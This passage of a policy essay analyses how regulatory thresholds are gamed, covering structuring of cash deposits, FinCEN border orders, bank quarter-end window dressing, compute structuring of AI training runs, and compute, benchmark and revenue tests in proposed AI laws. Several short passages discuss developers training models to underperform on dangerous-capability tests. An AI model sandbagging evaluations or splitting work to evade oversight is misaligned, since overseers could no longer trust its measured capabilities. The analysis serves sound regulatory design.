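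The result depends on the curve and how many bands the economist leaves out. Simple theory predicts a sharp spike at the limit, but Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, point out that real bunching is spread out, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary bumps in the distribution. Round numbers are another problem, because many people would deposit exactly $10,000, which needs no report, even if there were no limit. Checking for a similar spike at $5,000 or $15,000 would help separate a preference for round numbers from a wish to avoid the report.

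A bunching estimate also can't distinguish compliance from gaming. In the solvent town, an owner with 1,050 litres adds one case to the bunch whether they sell 50 litres or move them to a shed next door.

### Why a jump invites more adjustment

In *Bunching*, the economist Kleven (2016) distinguishes two kinds of limit. At a *notch*, the burden jumps when someone crosses the line, while at a *kink* it starts to rise from there, so someone just over the line bears only a little.

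Suppose each litre of solvent earns a workshop £1 a year. The town could charge a flat £500 to anyone who stores more than 1,000 litres (a notch), or 50p for each litre above 1,000 (a kink). The last two columns show how much an owner would gain or lose by storing the desired amount instead of stopping at 1,000.

| Desired stock | Extra earnings | With the flat £500 | With 50p a litre |
|---|---|---|---|
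| 1,050 litres | £50 | £450 worse off | £25 better off |
| 1,400 litres | £400 | £100 worse off | £200 better off |
| 1,600 litres | £600 | £100 better off | £300 better off |

Under the flat charge, every owner who wants between 1,000 and 1,500 litres does better by stopping at 1,000. None of them would cut back under the gradual charge, because each extra litre earns twice what it costs. The flat charge gives the strongest incentive to owners who want just over 1,000 litres, because they can avoid the £500 charge by giving up very little.

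In theory, nobody should hold a stock just above a notch. Anagol and colleagues note that real data always seem to include some people in that range, presumably because they don't know exactly where the line is or can't adjust precisely. The number of cases missing from that range therefore understates how many people would gain by moving below the notch.

Most safety limits are notches, including the cash-report limit, the EU's compute threshold and the export limits that Nvidia designed its chips to stay under.

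### Splitting cash deposits

Someone with $27,000 in cash can make three deposits of $9,000, none of which needs a report by itself. The money still enters the bank, so if it came from crime, the harm is unchanged, and investigators lose a record they might have used.

US authorities have treated splitting as a problem since the 1980s. In 1987, according to GAO, the Treasury began requiring banks to add up related transactions to counter it. A year later Congress allowed the Treasury to order reports on smaller sums in chosen areas, because legislators worried about launderers who stayed below $10,000. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports, which cover deposits that customers appear to have split. These measures show that officials believed splitting was common, but not how common it was. The cash reports can't settle this because they leave out most of the transactions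 just below the limit, so measuring the excess there would require the banks' own records.

The adding-up rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions in one business day as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day. In one of FinCEN's examples, a customer pays $5,000 into a personal account and later $6,000 into another. If the bank knows about both, it must report $11,000.

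The rule stops the simplest kind of splitting, but customers can still avoid it in two ways. The customer with $27,000 can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, so that no day's total reaches the limit. The rule also applies only if the bank knows that the transactions belong together. FinCEN has considered a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money transmitter, for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company does. If the agents had worked for unconnected companies, neither company would have seen the full $14,000.

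Knowing when separate cash transactions add up to more than $10,000 is also expensive. Some banks told GAO that they identify everyone who hands over cash, whatever the amount, in case later transactions take the total over the limit. One large bank starts at $500, and three others collect no identifying information until a single transaction exceeds $10,000. Combining transactions can make a report less useful. A large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators said they can't trace the money when a report combines unrelated transactions.

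A separate offence called *structuring* covers cases that the adding-up rule does not. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to cause a bank not to file a required report in order to evade the reporting rules. FindLaw's text of the section gives a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

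Structuring depends on purpose, so a customer cannot avoid the offence by spacing deposits further apart. Three deposits of $9,000 on successive days can be structuring, while a restaurant that happens to take $9,000 a day does nothing wrong by banking it. The two look identical in the bank's records and in a bunching estimate, so prosecutors need evidence of intent. The offence is therefore poorly suited to screening millions of transactions, but it is useful once an investigator has a suspect.

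### The border orders of 2025 and 2026

Splitting takes more work when the limit is lower. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered a lower limit along the border with Mexico to get more information on drug cartels' finances. Its *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025) required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions of more than $200 from 14 April to 9 September.

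Under the order, a customer would have needed 25 transactions of $200 to move $5,000 without a report, where one had been enough before. But the new limit also applied to nearly everyone else. Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego business that cashes cheques and sends money transfers, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. The order covered at least 99% of its transactions, and the business estimated that the extra paperwork would take 14 to 17 hours a day.

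The business sued, and a federal appeals court's July ruling, *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (9th Cir. 2026), describes the single week when the order applied there. The owner reported losing 50–60% of the customers in the shop to whom she explained the new requirements. Some said they would go to similar businesses in ZIP codes outside the order, and at least one such business was a five-minute drive away. One customer said that such a business had called to invite him over. A second San Diego business reported the same loss, and Texas businesses reported similar declines.

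These figures cover a short period and come from businesses that wanted the order stopped, but they are still good evidence that people will cross a nearby boundary to avoid a limit. They are weak evidence about criminals, because many of the customers were poor people without bank accounts who feared that the report would put them on a list of suspects. When these customers go elsewhere, the shop loses income but money laundering does not fall. Launderers could also avoid the order by making the same five-minute drive.

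The Treasury had foreseen this when it wrote the rules for such orders in 1989. It planned to send them privately to the businesses concerned, because criminals who learned of an order would go to a branch it did not cover. FinCEN published the 2025 order openly. The Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary block on it in the San Diego area because the court thought that FinCEN had probably needed to consult the public first and had failed to consider what compliance would cost. These reasons had little to do with evasion. One judge dissented, arguing that the business had not shown harm serious enough to justify the block.

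By then FinCEN had raised the order's limit from $200 to $1,000, effective September 2025. It also extended the area to parts of Arizona and later New Mexico. A customer with $5,000 needs six transactions to avoid a report at the $1,000 limit, compared with 25 at $200. The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 and covers many ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico. Most customers have to drive further to leave a wider area, but those who live beside its edge still do not.

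FinCEN lowered the reporting limit but not the total above which businesses must combine transactions. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for the version of the limit that took effect in March, gives that total as $10,000. A business therefore doesn't have to report a customer who cashes a $950 cheque and exchanges $950 of foreign currency in the same visit. By the same reasoning, a customer could move $9,500 in a day through ten $950 transactions without being reported.

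Two other rules cover part of this gap. The offence of structuring extends to these orders, so it covers splitting a sum to avoid the border limit. Money services businesses must also report suspicious transactions that add up to $2,000 or more. Both rules depend on a clerk noticing something odd. A rule that applied automatically when a customer's transactions in a day totalled more than $1,000 would not depend on that, but it would require small shops to keep track of every customer's visits. FinCEN has published no figures on how many transactions moved to just below $200 or $1,000, so the effect of the orders on splitting is unknown.

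### Banks on the last day of the quarter

Unlike splitting, which reduces the size of each piece, timing reduces the total on the day it is measured. Banks are unusually well placed to do this because they can shed a large part of their balance sheets in a day and take it back soon afterwards.

The international *leverage ratio* rule requires a bank's capital (roughly, its shareholders' money) to be at least 3% of its total exposure, which consists mostly of its assets. The minimum is higher for the largest banks. At a lower ratio, smaller losses can make a bank insolvent. The easiest exposures to shed are *repos*, very short loans secured by bonds. A bank that lends or borrows through repos can let them expire just before the reporting date and start new ones just after.

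Suppose a bank has £5 billion of capital and £125 billion of assets, a ratio of 4%. For the last five days of a 90-day quarter, it cuts its assets to £100 billion. If the regulator looks only at the last day, the ratio is 5%. If the regulator averages the assets over all 90 days, they come to £123.6 billion and the ratio is 4.04%. To report 5% under the average, the bank would have to keep its assets around £100 billion all quarter.

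Munyan (2015) studied confidential daily data on a large part of the US repo market in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*. Banks from outside the US withdrew an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, about 10% of that market. This was more than twice the fall across the whole market during the 2008 crisis. Daily data were needed to see the withdrawal because quarterly accounts would contain only the reduced figures.

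US banks had to calculate their leverage from average assets over the quarter, while most European banks reported the position on its last day. A general fall in the demand for cash at quarter-end should have affected both groups, so the concentration of the withdrawals among foreign banks suggests that the reporting rule caused it. European and American banks also differ in other ways, but the repeated timing makes most other explanations unlikely.

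Averaging a ratio over the quarter removes the incentive to lower it on the last day only if the people a firm wants to reassure look at the average. The US investment bank Lehman Brothers used a type of repo that its accountants treated as a sale, which took about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. According to the 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, this lowered its published net leverage, a ratio of assets to capital, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman was trying to reassure investors and rating agencies, who saw the figure for the last day. It took the assets back within days and failed that September.

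In both cases the adjustment left the danger in place for most of the quarter and may have added to it. Munyan found that the withdrawals spilled over into the market for bonds from US government-sponsored agencies and affected money market funds, which had to put their cash elsewhere. The Basel Committee, which writes international bank rules, called such window dressing unacceptable in 2018, partly because it could disrupt markets.

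### Year-end scores for systemic importance

The largest international banks face a similar incentive at the end of the year. Regulators give each one a score for how much damage its failure would do, based on its size, its links to other banks and several other indicators. The extra capital a bank needs rises in steps with its score. A bank that scores 229 points needs extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores 230 needs 1.5%. For a bank with €500 billion of such assets, that one point raises the requirement by €2.5 billion.

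*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' activities at year-end with those in other quarters. Systemically important banks cut several of the activities that feed into their systemic importance scores, and the cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain. The scores therefore understate how important these banks are during the rest of the year. They also rank the banks wrongly, since some find it easier than others to shrink for a few days.

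US banks do this too, although averaging had removed most of their incentive to do it for the leverage ratio. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, found that the banks did so mainly by reducing their derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter. The surcharge score used the amount outstanding on 31 December. The same banks faced an average under one rule and a single date under the other, so national habits are unlikely to explain the difference.

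Some of these cuts may reduce risk a little. Two banks that cancel derivatives that offset each other, and don't replace them, have fewer contracts to untangle if one of the banks fails. Cuts that banks reverse in January give no such benefit for the rest of the year. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed averaging most of the indicators over the year.

Averages can hide short peaks. A bank with £5 billion of capital could hold £95 billion of assets for 80 days and £140 billion for ten. Its average would be £100 billion and its reported ratio 5%, although the ratio was below 3.6% on those ten days. A bank can fail on its worst day, so a regulator worried about short peaks also needs a limit on the daily figure. The two token buckets work the same way, with one limiting bursts and the other long-run use.

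### Loans that lasted 364 days

A limit can also depend on how long something lasts. Under the first Basel accord, the 1988 agreement on bank capital, a bank that promised to lend a company up to $100 million for more than a year generally needed $4 million of capital before the company had borrowed any of the money. If the promise was for a year or less, the bank needed none.

Banks responded by offering 364-day commitments, which they could renew each year. The limit was a notch, so a commitment two days longer would have incurred the whole charge, and banks needed only a tiny adjustment to avoid it.

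The shorter commitment reduced a bank's risk if the bank could refuse to renew at the end of the year for a borrower in trouble. But a bank that always renewed kept nearly all the risk of a five-year commitment, and a borrower in sudden difficulty could still draw the full $100 million on any day before the commitment expired.

The crisis of 2007 tested a large group of these commitments. Banks had set up separate companies, called conduits, that used short-term borrowing to buy loans and other assets. The banks promised to support the conduits if investors stopped lending. They kept many of these promises under a year to reduce the capital charge, and avoided most of it. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, examined conduits that held $1.3 trillion of assets. When investors withdrew, the banks bore most of the losses. Banks with more exposure to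 conduits also had lower share returns at the start of the crisis.

Later versions of the accord made the one-year line less important. The second version counted short commitments at 20% of their value, up from zero, and longer ones at 50%. Reforms agreed in 2017 dropped the distinction by length and counted most commitments at 40%. They kept a lower rate, 10%, for commitments that a bank can cancel at any time without notice. This gives banks a reason to write cancellation clauses, which reduce the risk only if banks are willing to use them.

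### Dividing an AI training run

A limit on training compute has the same problem if the people counting see only part of the total. If a developer split a training run among several companies that rent out computers, each might see a workload well below the limit, just as each of the two money-transfer agents saw only $7,000.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call splitting a training run to avoid oversight *compute structuring*, after the offence of splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Dividing a run used to be impractical because chips had to exchange results constantly, but newer methods reduce this exchange, often by a factor of up to 500. Kryś and colleagues conclude that compute structuring has become significantly more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it and document no cases.

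OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre. Developers may divide a run this way because a single site doesn't have enough electricity, so using several sites is not in itself a sign of evasion. A rule that treated every divided run as suspect would flag many legitimate runs.

Dividing a run also doesn't change the total that the law counts, so a developer who splits a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations among four providers is still over the EU's limit. The split would only make the total harder for outsiders to discover, which would matter only if the regulator relied on the providers' records to catch dishonest developers.

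Splitting would probably reduce the harm very little, because the developer would still perform about the same number of operations and end up with a similar model. Early models trained over ordinary internet connections did worse on tests than other models of their size, so splitting may make a model somewhat less capable, but Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear whether that gap will last.

The obvious remedy is to add up each customer's use across providers. Banks can apply their adding-up rule within one institution, but here competing companies would have to share customer information. They would also need a reliable way to tell when two accounts belong to the same developer. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads is moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

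## How to choose the quantity a limit is written in

Some quantities are much easier to split or postpone than others, and some drift much faster. A rule-maker can therefore avoid part of the trouble by choosing carefully what to count. Five criteria matter most:

- closeness to the harm, meaning how few steps separate the count from the bad outcome
- stability of the conversion factor, both over time and from one case to another
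- ease of checking, so that an outsider gets the same figure as the person who reports it
- availability before the harm occurs
- cost of gaming, meaning what someone has to give up to lower the count without lowering the harm

These criteria often conflict. A pilot's age is easy to check but only loosely related to the risk of a crash. A medical assessment is more closely related to that risk, but doctors may disagree about it and a pilot can hide symptoms.

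How much each criterion should count depends on what happens to people who exceed the limit. The worse a false alarm is for them, the more sense it makes to use a measure closer to the harm, even if it takes months of testing.

### Tying a limit to an index

Rule-makers can sometimes make a limit more stable by tying it to another quantity, as the trading-halt triggers are now tied to the level of share prices. Pollution rules use both fixed and variable limits. Since 1995 the US has capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at a fixed tonnage. When it phased out lead in petrol, it limited the grams of lead per gallon, so the permitted total rose and fell with the amount of petrol produced.

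*Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) works out when an indexed limit is better than a fixed one. Its model compares economic costs and benefits, but a simpler version gives nearly the same answer. Let $Q$ be the ideal limit, which the rule-maker would choose with full knowledge of conditions at the time, and let $I$ be the index, with averages $\bar{Q}$ and $\bar{I}$. Their coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by average) are $v_Q$ and $v_I$, and their correlation is $\rho$. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the actual limit and $Q$.

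The best fixed limit is $\bar{Q}$, and its expected loss is

$L_F = \bar{Q}^2 v_Q^2$.

A proportional limit, $\bar{Q}I/\bar{I}$, has the same average, and its expected loss is

$L_P = \bar{Q}^2 (v_I^2 + v_Q^2 - 2\rho v_I v_Q)$.

The proportional limit is better when $L_P < L_F$, which means $v_I^2 < 2\rho v_I v_Q$, or

$\rho > \dfrac{v_I}{2v_Q}$.

A proportional limit follows every swing of the index, including those unrelated to the ideal limit. If it moves twice as far as it should, it overshoots the right level by as much as a fixed limit would fall short, which is where the 2 comes from.

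If the index has a coefficient of variation of 0.30 and the ideal limit has one of 0.20, the correlation between them must exceed 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, for an indexed limit to have a lower expected loss than a fixed one. The required correlation falls to about 0.73 if the rule-maker also fine-tunes the average level of the indexed limit, as Newell and Pizer allow. The table gives the expected loss as a percentage of the loss from a fixed limit. Its last column is for a limit that follows the index partly, by the amount that minimizes the expected loss.

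| Correlation | Fixed limit | Proportional limit | Partly indexed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 175% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 55% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 25% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a proportional limit would do much worse here than a fixed one. If the index varied more than twice as much as the ideal limit, even a perfect correlation would not make the proportional limit better than a fixed one. Partial indexing never does worse than a fixed limit if the rule-maker knows the correlation and how much the index and the ideal limit each vary, but Newell and Pizer could think of few if any real examples of it. Applying their result to carbon dioxide, they found that tying a country's cap to its economic output would help in some countries and do harm in others.

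For training compute, an obvious index is the size of the largest training runs. If legislators want the limit to identify frontier models, the ideal limit rises with those runs, and the correlation between the two is close to 1. If they want it to keep covering models with a particular capability, the ideal limit falls as methods improve, while the largest runs keep growing. The correlation is then negative, and indexing would be worse than keeping the limit fixed. The formula is meant for moderate swings around an average, not fortyfold growth, but an index that moves the limit in the wrong direction cannot help at any scale.

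Squared loss also treats a limit that is 10% too loose and one that is 10% too tight as equally bad, which someone worried about a catastrophe might reject. People may also change the index in response to the limit. Newell and Pizer mention that a pollution limit tied to output may in effect subsidise output. Fuel standards that loosen for bigger vehicles similarly encourage manufacturers to build them.

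### Measures that distort conduct

Pay schemes have a similar problem with gaming, which the economist George Baker studied in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). An employer can't pay directly for what it cares about, such as the firm's long-run value, so it pays for something else, such as this year's sales.

In Baker's model a person can take several actions. One unit of action $i$ changes the goal by $f_i$ and the measure by $g_i$, and doing an amount $a_i$ of it costs $a_i^2/2$. Someone paid at a rate $b$ for each unit of the measure will choose $a_i = bg_i$, so they put most effort into whatever moves the measure most. If the person doesn't mind risk and the employer picks the best rate, the arrangement achieves a fraction

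$S = \dfrac{(\sum f_i g_i)^2}{\sum f_i^2 \sum g_i^2}$

of the benefit that the employer could get by paying for the goal directly. The fraction is 1 when every action moves the measure in proportion to its effect on the goal, and 0 when the two sets of effects are unrelated.

Suppose a developer can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge either by removing the knowledge or by training the model to do badly on that kind of test. If a unit of either action lowers the score by one point but only removal reduces the harm, then $f = (1, 0)$, $g = (1, 1)$ and the fraction is a half. If training the model to do badly instead lowers the score by two points per unit, the fraction drops to a fifth.

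This formula does not include how well the measure tracked harm in the past. Test scores may have tracked danger almost perfectly when no developer had a reason to train a model to fail. To predict distortion, a regulator therefore has to list the ways people could change the measure and work out how each would affect the harm. If the measure is training compute, a smaller training run lowers both, but switching to a more efficient method or distilling a larger model lowers the compute count and leaves most of the capability.

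Baker's employee earns a little more for every unit, whereas a legal threshold matters mainly to people close to it. The exact fractions therefore don't apply to thresholds, but the same comparison of actions does.

### Candidates for AI law

Legislators and their advisers have proposed at least six quantities for deciding which AI models or developers a law should cover.

| Quantity | What it is closest to | When it is available | Ease of checking | A way to lower it without lowering the danger |
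|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources used to build a model | Before training | Good, with the developer's records | Use more efficient methods |
| Benchmark score | General ability | After training | Good, if everyone uses the same setup | Train the model to underperform |
| Evaluated dangerous capabilities | The harm itself | After training | Poor, because evaluators use different methods | Test weakly |
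| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After sales begin | Very good | Keep the model in-house |
| Development spending | Scale of the whole research effort | During development | Fair, depending on the definition | Move work to another company |
| Number of users | Reach | After release | Fair, from the company's logs | Sell through other companies |

Training compute is the earliest measure available, but models with equal operation counts can pose different risks. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that models trained on images and sound as well as text can need more operations, so a model may have a higher count without being better at anything dangerous.

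Evaluations of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring the harm, but companies run them differently. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, two models with similar abilities can fall on opposite sides of a threshold because their developers measure risk differently. One developer would then pause its release while the other went ahead. A law that used these evaluations would need a common method or a single body to do the testing.

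An older model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used compute to define one tier and capability to define the next. In the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a system that took $10^{24}$ operations was initially of "medium concern". It moved up a tier if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or was at or very near the frontier. Officials could apply the compute threshold immediately and use the capability test to correct a system's tier later. Mowshowitz thought the compute figure was too low.

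The number of users is a useful measure for harms that spread through wide use, such as bad medical advice. It doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball sets the threshold at 25 million monthly users in the US, averaged over the previous twelve months and added up across affiliated companies. Averaging prevents one busy month from triggering the rule, but it also means that a product that gained 100 million users on its first day would take three months to reach the threshold.

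Revenue and spending measure a whole company, so they provide little information about any one model. Revenue is easier to check because auditors already check it, but it has the weakest connection to danger. Spending includes failed experiments, teacher models and researchers' salaries, which a count of one model's training compute leaves out. Like a fixed compute limit, a fixed spending limit allows more capable models each year, because a given capability becomes cheaper to develop. General inflation has the opposite effect on a spending limit.

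### Benchmarks drift too

Benchmarks measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it, which seems to avoid the drift in compute limits, but they have a maximum score that models now reach quickly. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revisions could hardly explain a rise of that size.

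A legal limit of 50% on Tier 4, set in July 2025, would soon have covered too many models to single out the frontier, as the EU's compute threshold may now do. The test also stops measuring differences in ability near the top of its range, where a model that scores 98% may be slightly or vastly better than Astra. In the simple model, $x$ cannot go above 100 while $H$ keeps rising, so the harm that goes with a top score grows.

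Regulators can add harder questions to a test, but they then need a way to compare the new scores with the old ones. The law would also have to specify the test setup, because the same model can score differently under different setups, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

### Requiring both tests or either

Every candidate quantity misses something, so most of the recent bills combine two or more. A rule that applies only when a developer meets both of two tests misses more dangerous developers than a rule that applies when a developer meets either, but it wrongly catches fewer harmless ones. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both tests would then miss 36% of dangerous developers and wrongly catch 1% of harmless ones, while requiring either would miss 4% and wrongly catch 19%.

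| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both must be met | 36% | 1% |
| Either suffices | 4% | 19% |

A rule that applies only when a model meets both tests suits burdensome duties and mild dangers, while a rule that applies when a model meets either test suits light duties and severe dangers. If the compute threshold has become too high, the first rule will miss dangerous models, and if it has become too low, the second will catch harmless ones, however good the other test is.

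A limit that applies only when two tests are both met is easier to game, because a developer can avoid it by staying under whichever threshold is easier to stay under. Nvidia did this when it slowed the links on its chips but left their processing speed unchanged. If meeting either test is enough to trigger the limit, the developer has to stay under both thresholds.

Different measures seldom make independent mistakes. Revenue and user numbers both miss a company that has not released a product, so a limit triggered by either one catches few cases that a limit using only one would miss. A second measure helps most when it catches the cases that the first is likely to miss.

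Some companies' safety policies have the weakness of a "both" test, which is met only when every condition holds. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta's framework requires safeguards only when a model has all the "enabling capabilities" that a threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs of risk. A model with four of five necessary capabilities would not trigger Meta's safeguards, even if someone could easily get the fifth elsewhere. Testing errors make this weakness worse. If evaluators have an independent 90% chance of detecting each of five capabilities, they have only a 59% chance of finding all five in a model that has them.

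### Revenue floors in California and Congress

Under California's SB 53, coverage depends on compute, and the heaviest duties depend on revenue. A company that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. The same changes removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

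The second tier applies only to organizations that meet both conditions, which makes sense if a small company would struggle to pay for the extra work. A laboratory with no sales still has the basic duties.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, put its revenue test in the definition of a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to meet that definition. This threshold was only a tenth of California's, but it had greater consequences, because a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train a model far above $10^{26}$ operations without having to report anything. Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at about $32 billion before it had a product, could have been in that position, though outsiders don't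 know how much compute it has used.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It removed the revenue floor from the bottom tier and added a test of development spending to the upper ones. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes its three tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over three years | Development spending over three years | Added duties |
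|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than $10^{26}$ | No test | No test | Publish model reports, report incidents |
| Large | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor to confirm compliance with it |
| Very large | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed organisation judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

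This fixed the bottom tier but left the same gap in the higher tiers, where a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests. King notes that a venture could spend well over $10 billion on research before earning anything and still not count as large, let alone very large. King proposes that either revenue or spending should be enough for the top tier.

That would close the gap, but it could put too many companies in the top tier. If the law counts all revenue, a supermarket chain or a bank that trained a single model above $10^{26}$ would qualify because of its ordinary business. A spending test alone would probably work better. Revenue tests are usually meant to spare companies that can't afford the duties, and a company that spends $10 billion on development can afford an auditor. The bill counts that spending however a company accounts for it, so relabelling an expense as an investment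 doesn't lower the total.

All three tiers also depend on the compute line. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ operations, and a company whose models all stayed below that line would fall outside every tier, however much it spent. King therefore suggests also covering companies whose models score high on any one of a set of benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. This is a good use of an "either" test, since benchmarks can catch efficient models that fall below the compute line. To avoid being covered, a developer below that line would have to make its model underperform on every benchmark.

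The table describes the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the draft act, doesn't override stronger state laws. Developers in California would therefore also face that state's tiers.

### Designation below the EU's line

The European Union uses official judgement instead of a second number. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if training it took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, and numbers of business and individual users. A model is presumed to have a high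 impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it.

The Commission can weigh these factors together, so a model does not have to reach a fixed mark on any of them. A small distilled model with alarming test results could qualify, and so could a moderately capable model with an enormous number of users. A developer whose model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP may also argue that it poses no systemic risk.

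This flexibility makes gaming harder, since a developer cannot know exactly which figure to stay under. It also makes the law less predictable, and officials still have to notice a model before they can designate it. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the line. The Commission gained its main enforcement powers only in August 2026, and its staff have many models above the line to deal with.

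### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit a rate of change. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released a draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

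The quoted clause does not name a unit, and finding one will be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) observed that measures of recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems) did not yet exist. If each company set bounds in its own unit, those bounds would be no easier to compare than the companies' current risk evaluations.

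Percentage points on a benchmark would be the simplest unit for a limit, but probably the worst. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by about 79 points a year, so a cap of 20 points a year would have been far too tight. Scores have now reached 97.6%, which leaves at most 2.4 points to gain, so the same cap would no longer restrict anyone.

Measurement error is also a bigger problem for growth than for a level, because growth is the difference between two scores. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2. A developer whose model had not improved at all would appear to exceed a 5-point cap on growth about one time in eight. A developer could also cheat by overstating the old model's score or understating the new one's.

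A measure without a ceiling would be better. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A rule could allow one doubling a year, and a doubling would mean the same thing at any level. But someone has to measure how long people take, which is slow and expensive for tasks that last a month. The tasks are also mostly software work, so a model could become much better at biology without reaching the limit.

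A cap on growth also doesn't limit the level eventually reached. A limit of one doubling a year allows an eightfold increase in three years. If the rule counted by calendar year, a developer could double the level with a release in December and double it again with another in January.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified level of capability. The unit could then be months spent at each level. A company whose model reached a level, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, would have to wait a set time and pass safety checks before building anything at the next level. Evaluators would only have to decide whether a model had reached a level, without measuring the distance between levels. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test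 models before even internal use, so one body could apply the same tests to every company.

The drawback is that such tests come only after training. The draft's other option, a limit on inputs, would apply earlier. Officials could cap the growth of each company's research computing, which is broader than the compute used for one model. Baker's result suggests that companies would respond by putting more effort into efficient methods, which raise capability without raising measured compute. Officials could tighten the cap as efficiency improved, but estimates of that improvement vary so widely that a proportional adjustment might well do worse than a partial one.

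The most promising design would probably make a company pause if either its research computing grows too fast or one of its models reaches a new level too soon. The consequences of a violation would justify the expense of testing. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

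Whatever the unit, Congress should avoid naming a particular test in the law. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months.

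## Keeping a threshold up to date

Even a well-chosen unit needs a new number from time to time. Rule-makers have four main ways to supply one:

| Method | What sets off a change | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic formula | A date | Conversion of trading-halt percentages into points | Follows its index even when the harm does not |
| Scheduled review | A date, then somebody's decision | California's yearly recommendations on its AI definitions | Nobody has to act on the result |
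| Delegated power | An official's decision | The European Commission's power over the EU compute threshold | The official may never use it |
| New law | A vote in the legislature | Bills in Congress to raise the cash-report limit | Slow, and reopens other disputes |

### Deciding in advance or case by case

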